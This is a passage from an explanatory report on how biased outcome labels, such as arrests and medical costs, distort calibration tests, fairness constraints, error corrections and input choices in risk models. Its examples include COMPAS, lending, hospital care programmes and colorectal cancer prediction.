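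A predictor can fail a calibration test without being seriously unfair. Twenty hidden cases would leave calibration almost unchanged at the other nine scores. The number of hidden cases needed to fail the test also depends on the sample size, since a test on more defendants can detect a smaller difference. The 7% figure is more informative because it implies that white defendants' true reoffending rate is, on average, 7 percentage points higher than their recorded rate.

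The same method can clear a score that fails the calibration test. Fogliato and colleagues built a score from data on people sentenced in Pennsylvania's criminal courts between 2004 and 2006, and tested it on 55,031 of them. It clearly failed. The paper says in one place that the score overestimates the risk of white offenders and in another that it underestimates it. The first must be right, because the coefficient for white offenders is negative, which means that they had fewer new arrests than Black offenders with the same score. Also, counting white offenders who reoffended without being arrested could correct only an overestimate.

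Restoring calibration would take 1,001 hidden white recidivists. Since 13,552 white offenders had a new arrest, police would need to have missed only 6.9% of all white reoffenders. But 88% of the hidden recidivists would have to be in the top half of the scores. If more than about 13% of all white offenders were hidden recidivists, the bias would reverse and the score would underestimate white offenders' risk.

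An official who saw only the arrest data might lower white offenders' scores to correct the apparent bias. If police had missed even a modest number of white reoffenders, this change would create a disparity in how the scores reflect true risk where none existed. If police had missed more Black reoffenders than white ones, as the figures for robbery and assault suggest, the original score would have overestimated white offenders' risk by more than the arrest records show.

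### How plausible are the worst cases?

A plausible amount of hidden reoffending would overturn these results. COMPAS fails the regression test if police are about 18% more likely to catch Black reoffenders than white ones (100% against 85%). The gap was larger than that in Florida speeding tickets, and probably much larger in Seattle drug arrests.

But those gaps concern single offences or arrests per seller, while a court score predicts whether someone has any new arrest over two years. A person who offends repeatedly could be arrested for any one of the offences. At the local arrest rates for simple assault, a person who commits one assault has a 54% chance of arrest in Nashville and a 26% chance in Memphis. For a person who commits five, the chances of at least one arrest rise to 98% and 78% if each case is independent. Differences between groups should therefore be smaller among frequent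 offenders, and many of the people who reoffend without being rearrested probably do so only once or twice.

The hidden recidivists are unlikely to all fall on one side of the cutoff. Fogliato and colleagues never saw this in simulations where the chance of arrest rose or fell steadily with a person's risk. They accept that their widest ranges are probably too cautious, but the recorded data alone cannot rule out such an extreme split.

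Those ranges can be too wide to be useful. COMPAS has a recorded AUC of about 0.69 for white defendants, which means that about 69% of the time, a randomly chosen white defendant who was rearrested has a higher score than a randomly chosen one who was not. If 5% of white defendants reoffended without being rearrested, the AUC for actual reoffending could be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.76. If 12% did, it could be anywhere from 0.51, which is barely better than chance, to 0.84.

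Stronger assumptions narrow the range of estimates, but the results depend heavily on which assumption the analyst picks. Fogliato and colleagues used the COMPAS data to try to estimate the share of reoffenders whom police miss, assuming that this share is constant within each group. When they also assumed that at least some kinds of defendant are certain to reoffend, they estimated that police miss 12% to 18% of white reoffenders and 7% to 12% of Black ones. When they assumed instead that a defendant's features determine exactly who reoffends, the estimates rose to about 55% and 43%. COMPAS still passed the calibration test after they corrected for one set of the lower estimates, but they doubt the assumptions behind all of these figures.

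Dropping the assumption that police catch every Black reoffender adds more uncertainty. If 12% of defendants in each group are hidden recidivists, then with the counts from Flores and colleagues, the true false positive rate could be anywhere from 3% to 27% for white defendants and from 23% to 57% for Black defendants. These ranges overlap, so it is no longer certain that Black defendants have the higher rate. The ranges for the false negative rate overlap too. Fogliato and colleagues say that the assumption does not affect their results qualitatively. Their formulas do work for each group separately, but the comparison between groups can depend on the assumption.

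Better outside evidence could narrow the ranges. The FBI data used in the study of violent arrests are not enough on their own, because they do not identify offenders and so do not show how many people reoffended without being arrested. Surveys that ask people about their own crimes can provide some of this information. But researchers have mainly surveyed young people in particular places, such as Philadelphia and Maricopa County, Arizona, and the results may not apply to the adults whom courts score.

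## Whether fairness constraints and error corrections repair the gap

Better measures take money and time to collect, so many researchers have instead tried to change how an algorithm learns from the flawed records. A fairness constraint forces the algorithm to treat groups alike in some respect, such as their true positive rates, and relies on an assumption about how the groups truly compare. An error correction adjusts the training, relying on estimates of how often the records are wrong.

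### How a constraint can recover the right decisions

Suppose a lender learns from records of 600 applicants from an advantaged group and 200 from a disadvantaged one. Half of each group has a strong profile, and 80% of those applicants are creditworthy. The other half has a weak profile, and 20% of them are creditworthy. The records are correct for the advantaged group, but they list half of the disadvantaged group's creditworthy applicants as bad risks. If wrongly accepting an applicant is as bad as wrongly rejecting one, the lender should accept the strong applicants from both groups.

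Ordinary training would not find this rule. Of the 100 strong applicants in the disadvantaged group, 80 are creditworthy but only 40 are recorded as creditworthy, so rejecting the whole group looks more accurate.

| Rule | Mistakes according to the records | True mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Accept strong applicants from both groups | 190 | 160 |
| Accept strong applicants from the advantaged group only | 170 | 220 |
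| Reject everyone | 350 | 400 |
| Accept everyone | 450 | 400 |

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, proved that an "equal opportunity" constraint can solve this problem. The constraint requires both groups to have the same true positive rate in the records, and these rates are correct here because the missed cases are random. Accepting the strong applicants in both groups meets the constraint, with a rate of 80% in each, but rejecting everyone in the disadvantaged group violates it, with rates of 80% and 0%. Rejecting all applicants would also meet the constraint, but it would add too many mistakes among the 600 applicants whose records are correct. Accepting the strong applicants in both groups is therefore the best allowed rule on the records, and it is also the best rule on the true outcomes.

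The proof assumes that the best classifier accepts the same share of each group and has the same error rate, η, in both, with its errors spread evenly. The groups therefore have the same true outcome rate. The records must be correct for one group and miss cases at random in the other, with no false records. Let r be the disadvantaged group's share of the data and d its detection rate. When wrong labels are the only problem, the remaining condition simplifies to

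1 − 2η > 2r(1 − d)(1 − η)

In the example, the condition holds because 0.6 > 0.2. If it fails because the disadvantaged group is too large or the outcome is too hard to predict, the constrained algorithm rejects everyone in both groups.

Blum and Stangl also allow for people who are missing from the data altogether. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to any data distribution and any class of models, if the most accurate classifier is fair and "robust" and the bias satisfies certain simple conditions.

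### When the constraint is the wrong one

A constraint helps if the right rule satisfies it on both the true outcomes and the recorded ones. Suppose only 60 of the 200 disadvantaged applicants have strong profiles, perhaps because of past discrimination. Accepting only the strong applicants gives a true positive rate of 80% in the advantaged group and 63% in the disadvantaged group. To equalise the rates, the lender would have to accept about 64 weak applicants from the disadvantaged group, most of whom would default, or turn away about 63 strong applicants from the advantaged group. Blum and Stangl accept that assuming equal outcome rates may be unrealistic in some settings, but suggest that the assumption suits some alleged crimes, where arrest rates differ greatly between groups but offending rates are similar.

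Demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates, depends on the same assumption. Blum and Stangl write that it fails when labels are wrong, but their argument works only when people are missing from the data. Changing a label does not change how many people a rule accepts. In the original example, the right rule accepts half of each group, and so satisfies demographic parity, only because both groups have the same share of strong applicants. Any simulation that starts with equal groups and then corrupts one group's labels will favour demographic parity for this reason, so the result is weak evidence about groups that really differ. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, identifies cases where constraints meant to improve fairness make some subgroups significantly worse off.

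"Equalized odds" requires equal false positive rates as well as equal true positive rates. Even when the groups are truly alike, missed cases can make the right rule violate this requirement. In the lending example, the right rule has a recorded false positive rate of 20% in the advantaged group and 40% in the other. *Understanding Algorithmic Discrimination in Health Economics Through the Lens of Measurement Errors* (Basu, Hammarlund and colleagues, 2021) concludes that enforcing equalized odds may increase discrimination when the outcome is measured with error.

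This could happen in an earlier example, where a cutoff selected 80% of ill people and 10% of healthy people in both groups, but missed diagnoses made the recorded false positive rates 14% in the first group and 28% in the second. A hospital could equalise the recorded rates by taking a random fifth of the first group and selecting four out of five of them by lottery instead of using the cutoff. The first group's recorded false positive rate would rise to 28%, and its true positive rate would stay at 80%. The hospital would then pass the audit, but the rule, which had been fair, would now select 24% of healthy people in the first group and 10% in the second. If selection meant detention, the first group would suffer most of the harm.

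### Reweighting can fix decisions without fixing risks

An analyst can also give some records more weight in training. In the original lending example, Blum and Stangl's formula counts each disadvantaged applicant recorded as creditworthy three times, which raises the group's recorded rate of creditworthiness to the advantaged group's 50%. The group's strong applicants then count as 120 good risks and 60 bad ones, and its weak applicants as 30 good and 90 bad, so training finds the right rule.

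Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, developed a more general method. They assume that the true labels satisfy a chosen fairness constraint, and that the recorded labels are as close to the true ones as a given amount of bias allows. For demographic parity, this implies that within each group

true odds = w × recorded odds

where w is a constant for the group. The algorithm trains a model, measures how far it violates the constraint, adjusts the weights and trains again. Jiang and Nachum prove that, with the right weights, this is equivalent to training on the true labels, though with a slightly different mix of people.

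Randomly missed cases do not fit this assumption. In the disadvantaged group, the recorded rates for strong and weak applicants are 40% and 10%, and the true rates are 80% and 20%. Correcting them requires multiplying the odds by 6 for strong applicants and by 2.25 for weak ones. Tripling the weight of recorded positives gives 67% and 25%. The constraint therefore corrects decisions at a cutoff of 50%, but because a disparity in the scores remains, a lender using a cutoff of 70% would accept strong applicants from the advantaged group and reject equally creditworthy ones from the disadvantaged group.

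Jiang and Nachum's clearest test used images of handwritten digits and had no demographic groups. They changed the labels of 20% of the training images to "2", then constrained the algorithm to predict "2" for 10% of images. Accuracy on the true labels was 96.2%, compared with 88.2% without the constraint and 97.9% for a model trained on correct labels. They also tested the method on five standard fairness datasets, including COMPAS, where it reduced the violation of demographic parity from 0.20 to 0.02 and raised the error rate from 31% to 35%. But they measured errors against the dataset's own recidivism labels, so we can't tell whether the decisions became better or worse at identifying people who would reoffend.

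### Correcting the loss with known error rates

If an analyst knows each group's error rates, the training itself can correct for them. A loss function L(S, Y) is the penalty for giving a score S to someone whose outcome is Y, and training looks for the scores with the lowest total penalty. The correction replaces L with a new loss whose average on the flawed records equals the average of L on the true outcomes. With detection rate d and false-record rate f, the new losses are

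Recorded positive: [(1 − f) × L(S, 1) − (1 − d) × L(S, 0)]/(d − f)

Recorded negative: [d × L(S, 0) − f × L(S, 1)]/(d − f)

Take 1,000 people with the same features, of whom 300 have a diagnosis. If doctors detect 60% of cases and never diagnose a healthy person, each diagnosis contributes 1.67 × L(S, 1) − 0.67 × L(S, 0). Each diagnosed person thus stands for 1.67 ill people, and the subtraction removes the missed cases from the count of healthy people. The total is

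300 × [1.67 × L(S, 1) − 0.67 × L(S, 0)] + 700 × L(S, 0) = 500 × L(S, 1) + 500 × L(S, 0)

This is the loss for 500 ill and 500 healthy people, so the model learns the true risk of 0.50. The correction has the same effect as the inversion formula, but an analyst can use it to train almost any model.

*Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) combines this loss with fairness constraints that are also corrected for the errors. Correcting only the loss and then enforcing a constraint on the raw records could bring back the problem with equalized odds.

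The correction works poorly when the records contain little information. If d is 0.55 and f is 0.45, each recorded positive contributes 5.5 × L(S, 1) − 4.5 × L(S, 0). Chance variation in the recorded rate then becomes ten times as large in the estimated risk.

### When the assumed rates are wrong

In the clinic example, the detection rates are 90% for the first group and 60% for the second. Suppose the clinic knows the first group's rate but has to guess the second's. The table shows the true risk of people in the second group with a corrected score of 0.40. People in the first group with that score have a true risk of 0.40.

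| Detection rate assumed for second group | True risk in second group at a corrected score of 0.40 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.60 |
| 75% | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.40 |
| 50% | 0.33 |
| 40% | 0.27 |

Assuming 90% for both groups leaves the original disparity, in which the second group's risk is 1.5 times the first's. Any guess between 40% and 90% makes the disparity smaller, though it may reverse its direction, so a rough correction can still help. A guess of 40% fully reverses the disparity, making the first group's risk 1.5 times the second's.

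Correcting in the wrong direction is worse than not correcting at all. If the true rates were 60% in the first group and 90% in the second, and the clinic assumed the reverse, people with a corrected score of 0.40 would have a true risk of 0.60 in the first group and 0.27 in the second. The ratio would be 2.25, compared with 1.5 without the correction. A court correcting for missed reoffending could easily make this mistake, because the group whose crimes the police miss more often seems to vary with the type of crime.

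An analyst cannot estimate the label error rates from the training data without further assumptions. *ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues, 2025) lets an analyst describe label errors in a short program of logical rules with probabilities, and then train a neural network through that program. The probabilities must come from knowledge of the field or from a small sample with both true and recorded labels. If the network learns them together with the risks, several answers fit the data equally well, some of them biased.

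### When treatment changes the outcome and the record

A hospital choosing patients for a care programme wants to know how ill each person would be without it. But some people in its records were in the programme, which may have improved their health and changed how well their costs reflect it. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023) reports signs of this in a reanalysis of the hospital audit data, with cost as a yes-or-no proxy for need.

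| Patients | Detection rate | False-record rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 62% | 37% |
| Not enrolled | 61% | 37% |
| Enrolled | 87% | 64% |

Enrolled patients were much more likely to have high costs, whether or not they had high need. Guerdan and colleagues consider this consistent with closer medical supervision. Because few patients enrolled, the overall rates are almost the same as the rates for patients who did not enrol. They would be badly wrong for predicting need among enrolled patients.

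Guerdan and colleagues' method uses one pair of error rates for treated people and another for untreated people. To predict outcomes without treatment, it trains only on untreated people, using the corrected loss. It gives more weight to untreated people who resemble those usually treated, so that the weighted sample represents everyone. The method assumes that past treatment decisions depended only on recorded features, that everyone had some chance of either decision, and that error rates do not vary with a person's features. They accept that the last assumption can be unreasonable, including in the hospital audit.

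An analyst who doesn't know the error rates can estimate them from two "anchors", a group of similar people in which no one has the true outcome and another in which everyone does. The recorded rate is the false-record rate in the first group and the detection rate in the second. A known overall rate of the true outcome can replace either anchor.

Guerdan and colleagues tested the method on simulated data that included both kinds of certain case. The table shows accuracy on the true outcome without treatment, with 60,000 samples. All three models account for treatment. A model trained on the true outcomes scored 77%.

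| Missed cases | False records | No error correction | Correction with estimated rates | Correction with true rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0% | 51% | 69% | 74% |
| 30% | 10% | 68% | 66% | 73% |
| 20% | 20% | 75% | 67% | 73% |
| 10% | 30% | 68% | 68% | 74% |
| 0% | 40% | 62% | 65% | 75% |

With the true error rates, the correction helped in every case except the one where both kinds of error were equally common. A cutoff of one half is still right in that case, so the uncorrected model already made good decisions. With estimated rates, the correction clearly helped only when nearly all the errors were of one kind, and in two of the five cases it made the model less accurate.

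The researchers then added errors to the outcomes in data from two programmes, a lottery for public health insurance in Oregon and a job training scheme. With the true error rates, the corrected model estimated the programmes' average effects about as well as a model trained on the true outcomes. It did badly with estimated rates whenever the analyst assumed that some people were certain to have the outcome; in the Oregon data, the highest estimated risk was only about 0.85.

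This mistake could create a group disparity, although the experiments did not compare demographic groups. Suppose doctors detect 60% of cases in each of two groups, and the highest true risk is 0.95 in the first group and 0.70 in the second. An analyst who assumes the riskiest people in each group are certain to have the condition would estimate detection rates of 57% and 42%. The corrected scores would then overstate risk by 5% in the first group and 43% in the second, even though the original records were equally accurate for both.

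### Experiments that corrupt labels on purpose

Researchers can measure the damage from label bias by starting with labels they trust, corrupting some of them for training, and testing on the originals. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* did this by changing some positive labels to negative in the disadvantaged group. The models had no fairness constraint or correction. The table gives the gap in true positive rates, in percentage points, on six of the datasets.

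| Data and disadvantaged group | No labels changed | 20% of positives changed | 80% changed | All changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, women | 1 | 9 | 40 | 48 |
| Income, women | 8 | 21 | 52 | 55 |
| Skin conditions, dark skin | 9 | 16 | 21 | 28 |
| Credit, people aged 25 or under | 7 | 10 | 22 | 25 |
| Employment, people who are not white | 5 | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| COMPAS, Black defendants | 17 | 21 | 21 | 15 |

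The gap grew most where a model could easily infer a person's group from the other features. In the COMPAS data the gap did not change significantly, but the corruption still did harm that an auditor looking only at the gap would overlook. A model that can barely distinguish the groups lowers its predictions for both, so it also misses more positives in the group whose labels were correct.

The researchers suggest that when as few as 20% of a group's positives are mislabeled, leaving the group out of the training data may be better than including it. Leaving it out reduced the gap in six of eight comparisons, but most reductions were no larger than the variation between training runs.

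These tests used correct labels to measure the gap. Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, also examined what an auditor with only corrupted labels would see. They trained models to outline faces in photographs, leaving the labelled outlines of men's faces unchanged and shrinking a share of the women's. They measured accuracy by overlap, which is the area shared by the predicted and labelled outlines divided by the total area they cover.

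| Share of women's outlines corrupted | Gap measured with corrupted labels | True gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11.4 points | 5.5 points |
| 75% | 10.0 points | 17.0 points |

When more of the labels were wrong, the model probably learned to draw women's faces too small. Its outlines then matched the shrunken labels better, so the measured gap fell slightly while the true gap tripled. A developer who chose between the two models by the measured gap would have picked the worse one.

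Parikh and colleagues also tried penalizing unequal error rates or unequal predictions, which works like a soft constraint. With half of the women's outlines corrupted, the true gap was 5.5 points without a penalty and between 5.6 and 5.8 with one. On images of skin lesions, the penalties cut the gap between lighter and darker skin from 19.6 points to between 13 and 14. But average overlap fell by about two points, so some of this improvement came from worse outlines on lighter skin.

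Parikh and colleagues' own method learned a separate labelling style for each group, then used the more accurate group's style for everyone. It reduced the true gap on faces from 5.5 points to 0.5 when half of the women's outlines were corrupted, and from 21.0 to 8.9 when all of them were. On skin lesions it reduced the gap to 6.7 points. For these results, a person had to specify which group had the better labels. When the method selected the group automatically, the gaps on faces fell only to 4.2 and 16.1 points. They therefore recommend that an expert check the labels before choosing the group, and warn that if every group's labels are biased, the method may reproduce the bias.

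## Whether adding race or more inputs narrows or widens the gap

A developer who has only flawed records can also change the model's inputs. The usual advice is to include every available input, and to add group membership if a calibration check fails. This works when the recorded outcome is accurate, but with a biased proxy it can make a score less accurate on the true outcome and widen the gap between groups.

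### Why more inputs usually help

Suppose a model uses features X, and a developer is considering adding an input, Z. If the outcome is measured accurately and the model predicts it as well as its inputs allow, adding Z cannot increase the mean squared error, because a useless Z would get no weight. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that this still holds if the proxy is the true outcome plus an error unrelated to any input. For a yes-or-no outcome, it also holds if the detection rate and the false-record rate are the same for everyone and the detection rate is the higher of the two.

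Adding group membership restores calibration for a similar reason. Suppose equal numbers of men and women have the same symptoms, and 40% of the men and 20% of the women are ill. A model without sex as an input gives them all a score of 0.30, which is too low for the men and too high for the women. With sex as an input, it gives the men 0.40 and the women 0.20. Mhasawade and colleagues explain that the best prediction from features and group together is calibrated in every group. This holds for whichever outcome the developer trains the model to predict.

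Researchers still give this advice. *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* keeps race in its model because 35.9% of Black patients had a cardiovascular event within three years, compared with 20.7% of White patients. It calculates that removing race from the finished model would understate an average Black patient's risk by about 3 percentage points. A model refitted without race would probably understate it by less, because inputs correlated with race would capture some of its effect.

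*What is the general Welfare?* (2025), a paper on welfare economics, defends race as an informative predictor of illness. It argues that critics have not explained why race being a social construct would make it inappropriate for prediction. It adds that few studies have measured how removing race affects health disparities.

### When an extra input does harm

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues work out what an extra input does to accuracy on the true outcome when the model predicts a proxy. Write S(X) for the best prediction of the proxy Y from X alone, and S(X, Z) for the best prediction from both. Adding Z changes the mean squared error on the true outcome Y* by

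E[Var(Y | X)] − E[Var(Y | X, Z)] − 2 × E[Cov(S(X, Z), Y* | X)]

The first two terms together are the improvement in predicting the proxy, which is never negative. The covariance in the last term is calculated among people with the same X, and it is positive if those with higher scores from the fuller model tend to have higher true outcomes. If it is zero or negative on average, and Z changes the scores at all, adding Z makes the score less accurate on the true outcome, and more so the more Z improves prediction of the proxy.

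A simpler rule applies when Z is a single input and the score changes by a constant amount for each unit of Z. A developer should drop Z if, among people with the same X, it is correlated in opposite directions with the proxy and the true outcome:

Cov(Y, Z | X) and Cov(Y*, Z | X) have opposite signs

Z can also do harm when the signs agree. Let c be the average change in the proxy for each unit of Z among people with the same X, and c* the same for the true outcome. The change in error is then

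c × (c − 2c*) × E[Var(Z | X)]

If c is positive, dropping Z helps whenever c is more than twice c*. The developer can calculate c from the records, but needs data or assumptions about the true outcome to calculate c*.

### Two people with the same arrest record

The theorem's main example is neighbourhood as an input to a court risk score. Suppose two people each have two past arrests. Police make an arrest for half of the offences in the first person's neighbourhood and a fifth of those in the second's, so the first person has committed about 4 offences and the second about 10. Suppose also that the average is 6 offences in both neighbourhoods, and that each person's future offending will be halfway between their own past offending and that average.

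| | Heavily policed area | Lightly policed area |
|---|---|---|
| Past arrests | 2 | 2 |
| Past offences | 4 | 10 |
| Expected future offences | 5 | 8 |
| Expected future arrests | 2.5 | 1.6 |

A model that includes neighbourhood correctly predicts more arrests for the first person. A court that reads the score as a risk of reoffending will treat that person as the more dangerous of the two, which is the wrong way round. A model with only past arrests gives them the same score. (If both people kept offending exactly as before, each could expect two more arrests, and neighbourhood would add nothing to the prediction.)

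Dropping neighbourhood narrows the gap in true risk at a given score but does not close it. With neighbourhood in the model, people with a score of 2.5 will commit 5 offences if they live in the heavily policed area and 12.5 if they live in the other area. Without it, the two people in the table have equal scores but will commit 5 and 8 offences. If one racial group lives mostly in heavily policed areas, its members face a lower implicit threshold than other people under both models, but the difference is larger when the model includes neighbourhood.

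Zanger-Tishler and colleagues describe the same situation with equations. Let Z be the level of policing, O past offending and R past arrests, with every variable scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1:

O = βZ + noise

Y* = βZ + noise

R = αZ + γO + noise

Y = αZ + γY* + noise

The noise terms in the first two equations have a covariance of δ, because people who offended before are more likely to offend again. If neighbourhood has no effect on offending (β = 0), then among people with the same past arrests, the covariance between policing and future offending is −αγδ. The researchers set α, γ and δ to 0.4, which makes this covariance −0.064. The covariance between policing and future arrests is 0.31.

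With these values, the two covariances have opposite signs only when β is below about 0.09. But by the formula with c and c*, dropping neighbourhood improves accuracy whenever β is below about 0.38. Including neighbourhood can therefore reduce accuracy even when it has a real effect on crime.

### Tests on court and hospital data

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues then used records of 25,918 felony arrests of Black and white people in a large US county between 2013 and 2019. They trained two models to predict the real rearrests in these records. One used age, number of past arrests and whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district, and the other left out the district.

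The researchers had no data on actual reoffending, so they simulated it. They gave each person a probability of reoffending of

P(Y* = 1) = logit⁻¹(−1 − age/100 + past arrests/2 + ρZ)

Here logit⁻¹ converts any number into a probability, and Z is 1 for an arrest in a heavily policed district and 0 otherwise. A 30-year-old with two past arrests has a 43% chance of reoffending if Z is 0. If Z is 1, the chance is 21% when ρ is −1 and 67% when ρ is 1.

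The model without the district predicted simulated reoffending better when ρ was negative, and the model with it did better when ρ was sufficiently positive. Because the researchers chose ρ, the test shows what a court would have to believe about crime to justify leaving out location, but not whether a real court should do so. Since ρ compares people with the same number of arrests, it could be negative even in a county where heavily policed districts have somewhat more crime. The evidence on unequal arrest differs between offences and cities, so no single value of ρ is likely to be right everywhere.

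The second test used the artificial patient records that Obermeyer and colleagues released after their hospital audit. These records already included a health outcome, so the researchers did not have to invent one. They trained two models to predict future medical costs. The larger used 150 inputs, covering current health, past costs, age, sex and race, while the smaller used only the 128 on current health.

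The researchers counted patients as high-need if they had at least three chronic conditions the following year. Choosing patients by the smaller model's scores enrolled more high-need patients and more Black patients at every programme size. Both models predicted cost, so the improvement came entirely from leaving out inputs.

This test does not show which of the 22 extra inputs caused the harm, because the researchers removed them all at once. Past costs are a likely cause, since they reflect the lower spending on Black patients. The measure of need also relies on the count of chronic conditions, which may undercount Black patients' illnesses.

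### Adding race to a model of cost

Mhasawade and colleagues varied only whether race was an input. They trained a lasso, a type of regression that discards weak predictors, on the same artificial records to predict cost without race. At the 55th percentile of its scores, where the hospital began asking doctors to consider enrolment, White patients had higher costs than Black patients but fewer chronic conditions.

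An auditor with only the cost data would conclude that the model overstated Black patients' costs relative to White patients' and might add race to correct it. When the researchers added race, the two groups' costs at the 55th percentile became equal, but the gap in chronic conditions widened.

The earlier example shows why. Each condition adds $3,000 to a patient's annual cost, and Black patients cost $1,800 less than equally sick White patients. Suppose a model's only input is an accurate count of conditions. Equally sick patients get the same score, so the score is fair on health even though it is miscalibrated on cost. If the developer adds race, the model gives Black patients scores $1,800 lower than those of equally sick White patients. A Black patient then needs 0.6 more conditions to get the same score as a White patient. In the hospital records, the score was unfair on health even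 without race, because the inputs included past costs.

Race can still be useful during training, as it was for Boeschoten and colleagues' corrected cost score. When predicting, they used the same value of race for every patient. The harm comes from letting a patient's own race lower the predicted cost.

### When race corrects for a flawed input

In other settings, leaving race out harms Black patients. In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) studied 77,836 adults in the southern United States, 69% of them Black, and predicted who would develop colorectal cancer within ten years. One important input was whether the person reported a close relative with the disease.

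Black participants were less likely than White participants to report an affected relative (5.9% against 8.4%) and more likely to say they did not know (7.2% against 4.4%). Yet a slightly higher share of Black participants developed the cancer (1.5% against 1.3%). After adjusting for age, White participants who reported a family history had 74% higher odds of cancer than those who did not, but reported family history made no difference for Black participants.

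A model without race has to give family history the same weight for everyone. In *Considering Race in Colon Cancer Prediction Reduces Disparities*, Pierson compares leaving out race to telling an algorithm to "pretend that family history is equally useful for everyone". The table shows how adding race changed the model.

| | Without race | With race |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in odds for family history, White participants | 26% | 80% |
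| Increase in odds for family history, Black participants | 26% | 2% |
| AUC, Black participants | 0.608 | 0.611 |
| AUC, White participants | 0.612 | 0.613 |
| Black share of the highest-risk half | 66.1% | 74.4% |

The model without race underestimated Black participants' risk and overestimated White participants' risk. Adding race improved calibration for both groups but barely changed how well the model ranked people within each group.

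Better handling of family history probably explains only part of the rise in the Black share. Only 6.7% of participants reported an affected relative. The model with race also estimated 38% higher odds of cancer for Black participants without a known family history than for similar White participants, and this difference affected far more people. Zink and colleagues attribute the higher odds to several causes, including unequal screening and access to care.

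Missing reports are also unlikely to fully explain why family history did not predict cancer in Black participants. Suppose 10% of people have an affected relative, which multiplies their risk by 1.74, and nine in ten of these family histories go unrecorded at random. People with a recorded family history would still have about 1.6 times the risk of everyone else. Some reports may therefore have been false, or something else may have differed between the groups. The result held when the researchers recoded family history in other ways and controlled for education, income and insurance. Whatever the cause, the model could capture this difference between the groups only by including race.

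### The same records can support either choice

An error in an input and an error in the outcome can produce the same data. Suppose everyone in two groups of equal size has the same recorded features, but 36% of the first group and 24% of the second have the recorded outcome.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded risk | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Score without group | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Score with group | 0.36 | 0.24 |
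| True risk if detection rates are 90% and 60% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| True risk if the outcome is accurate | 0.36 | 0.24 |

If everyone has the same true risk but doctors detect 90% of cases in the first group and 60% in the second, adding group membership as an input creates a disparity by lowering the second group's predicted risk. If the outcome is recorded accurately but the same features indicate different risks in the two groups, adding group membership removes a disparity. We can distinguish these situations only with outside knowledge of where the error lies.

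When the extra input Z is group membership, adding it helps if it moves the scores toward the true outcome. In the hospital data, race is a harmful input because it lowers the predicted cost of Black patients who are not healthier. For colorectal cancer, however, Black participants had a higher recorded rate. If doctors missed more cancers among Black people, the true difference would be even larger, and adding race would still move the scores in the right direction. A biased outcome therefore isn't always a reason to leave race out. Zink and colleagues checked that their results held under other definitions of the cancer outcome, and they warn that adding race may not improve prediction when the label is biased.

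### When the outcome is someone's decision

The error is especially hard to locate when the recorded outcome is a professional's decision. Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, used 376,211 visits to a Boston emergency department to predict whether staff admitted the patient. They trained two neural networks on information such as age, vital signs and the main complaint, and gave only one the patient's race.

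Adding race left accuracy at 76.8% and changed the AUC only from 0.838 to 0.839. But it raised White patients' predicted chance of admission by an average of 1.9 percentage points and lowered it by 3.1 points for Black patients and 5.0 points for Hispanic patients. The paper's abstract gives smaller reductions, which come from a version of the data with equal numbers in each group. A developer who compared the models only on overall accuracy would have missed these changes.

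The changes could make the predictions fairer or less fair. If Black and Hispanic patients were less ill in ways the inputs did not record, lower predictions would be right. If doctors were less willing to admit them when they were equally ill, the model with race learned that unequal treatment. The study did not measure how much patients needed admission, so its data cannot distinguish these explanations.

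In child welfare, *Comparison of Machine Learning Algorithms Identifying Children at Increased Risk* found that adding race to a lasso model narrowed the gap in predictive performance between Black and White children. But the model predicted placement outside the home. If agencies remove Black and White children from equally safe homes at different rates, a model can predict placement equally well for both groups and still be wrong about their safety.

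Changing the inputs can also alter many decisions with little effect on patients. Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, examined UTICalc, a calculator that estimates the risk of urinary tract infection in young children with a fever. When its 2022 version replaced race with previous infections and the duration of the fever, true positive rates became more equal. Of 112 Black children, 27 gained a recommendation for a urine test by catheter and 7 lost one. Of 180 other children, 8 gained one and 35 lost one.

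The researchers then estimated the value of the resulting care, mainly from its costs. The average value barely changed, from 0.9504 to 0.9499, while the gap between the groups fell from 0.015 to 0.007. The researchers report this reduction as statistically insignificant, which is doubtful because the reduction is three times its published standard deviation.

### Choosing which inputs to keep

Removing race or sex from the inputs does not remove the information if other inputs reveal it. In the experiments in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, corrupted labels widened the gap most where the inputs revealed group most clearly. A model could identify a patient's sex from a chest X-ray almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.998, but the AUC for identifying race in the COMPAS data was only 0.69. In two other datasets, label bias widened the gap less after the researchers removed the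 inputs most closely correlated with group. But this is a crude way to choose inputs, because an input that reveals a person's group may also help predict the true outcome.

Isley and colleagues propose choosing inputs by their relevance to the decision. They point out that the theorem on dropping inputs gives no practical way to select them. In their admissions experiment, they worked with staff to list 396 relevant measures, such as grades in particular courses and the strength of recommendation letters, then used a language model to score each application on every measure.

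The experiment tested the same inputs with accurate and biased labels. With accurate labels, adding inputs made the model fairer. A model trained on the original scores, which the researchers treated as the truth, favoured women by 0.67 points when its only input was a general numerical summary of each application's text. Adding the 396 measures removed this bias.

When trained on biased scores, the model that used both sets of inputs predicted those scores better than the model that used only the 396 measures, but it predicted the original scores worse. The smaller model showed almost no bias when the researchers changed an applicant's apparent gender, and it selected the most women and the strongest applicants. Deleting names, pronouns and other signs of gender from the applications worked less well, because a model could still identify gender from the remaining text with an AUC of 0.81.

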